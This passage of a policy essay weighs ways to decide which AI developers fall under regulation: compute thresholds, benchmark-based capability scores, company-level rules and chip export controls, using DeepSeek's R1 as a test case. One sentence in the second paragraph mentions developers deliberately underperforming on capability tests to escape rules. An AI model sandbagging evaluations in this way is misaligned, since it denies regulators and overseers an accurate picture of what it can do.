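Heim himself accepts that thresholds have to change. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote for the Commission, proposes regular reviews of the threshold with advice from expert groups. The law already lets the Commission change the threshold, so the obstacle is agreeing whether to raise or lower it.

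In another study in the same series, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring capability directly. Regulators would combine many benchmarks into one score, compare each model with a reference model, and update the method every six months. R1 would probably have scored high enough to be covered in January 2025 because of its math and programming results. But a regulator can run benchmarks only on a model that already exists, whereas a developer knows its planned compute before training starts. The choice of tests would also become a legal dispute, because it can change the result. V4-Pro, for example, looks close to the frontier on well-known benchmarks and far behind on unpublished ones. Companies might also deliberately do badly on the tests to escape the rules, a risk that Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss.

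Ball would regulate companies instead of models, because companies change their models almost every week. Rules for a company could cover all its models and its internal practices. This would solve the problem of R1's low training cost, but regulators would still have to decide which companies to include. A revenue threshold like California's $500 million would have excluded DeepSeek in January 2025, when it earned very little. A threshold based on total research spending might have included it. Ball's own plan is voluntary. It offers companies protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI, which would be worth less to a Chinese company that gives its models away.

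Two days after R1 topped Apple's download list, Ball also argued that the chip controls were always unlikely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a given benchmark score. He said such a company can train on the outputs of a better model. He also wrote that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized", and he considered the reinforcement learning behind o1 a fairly simple idea that good researchers could find for themselves.

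Ball still saw a point in compute controls against a determined state, although this argument is sometimes stretched into a claim that they are pointless. He expected chips to determine how many people a country could serve with AI, and he thought newer Nvidia chips might widen the American lead again. DeepSeek's later record supports the narrower argument. With some access to restricted chips, it kept producing models that were months, not years, behind the frontier. A threshold is even less able than a chip control to deny a capability, because regulators can only use it to decide which developers to question. For a foreign company that publishes its weights, a threshold can at most give regulators advance notice, based on the American models that came first.
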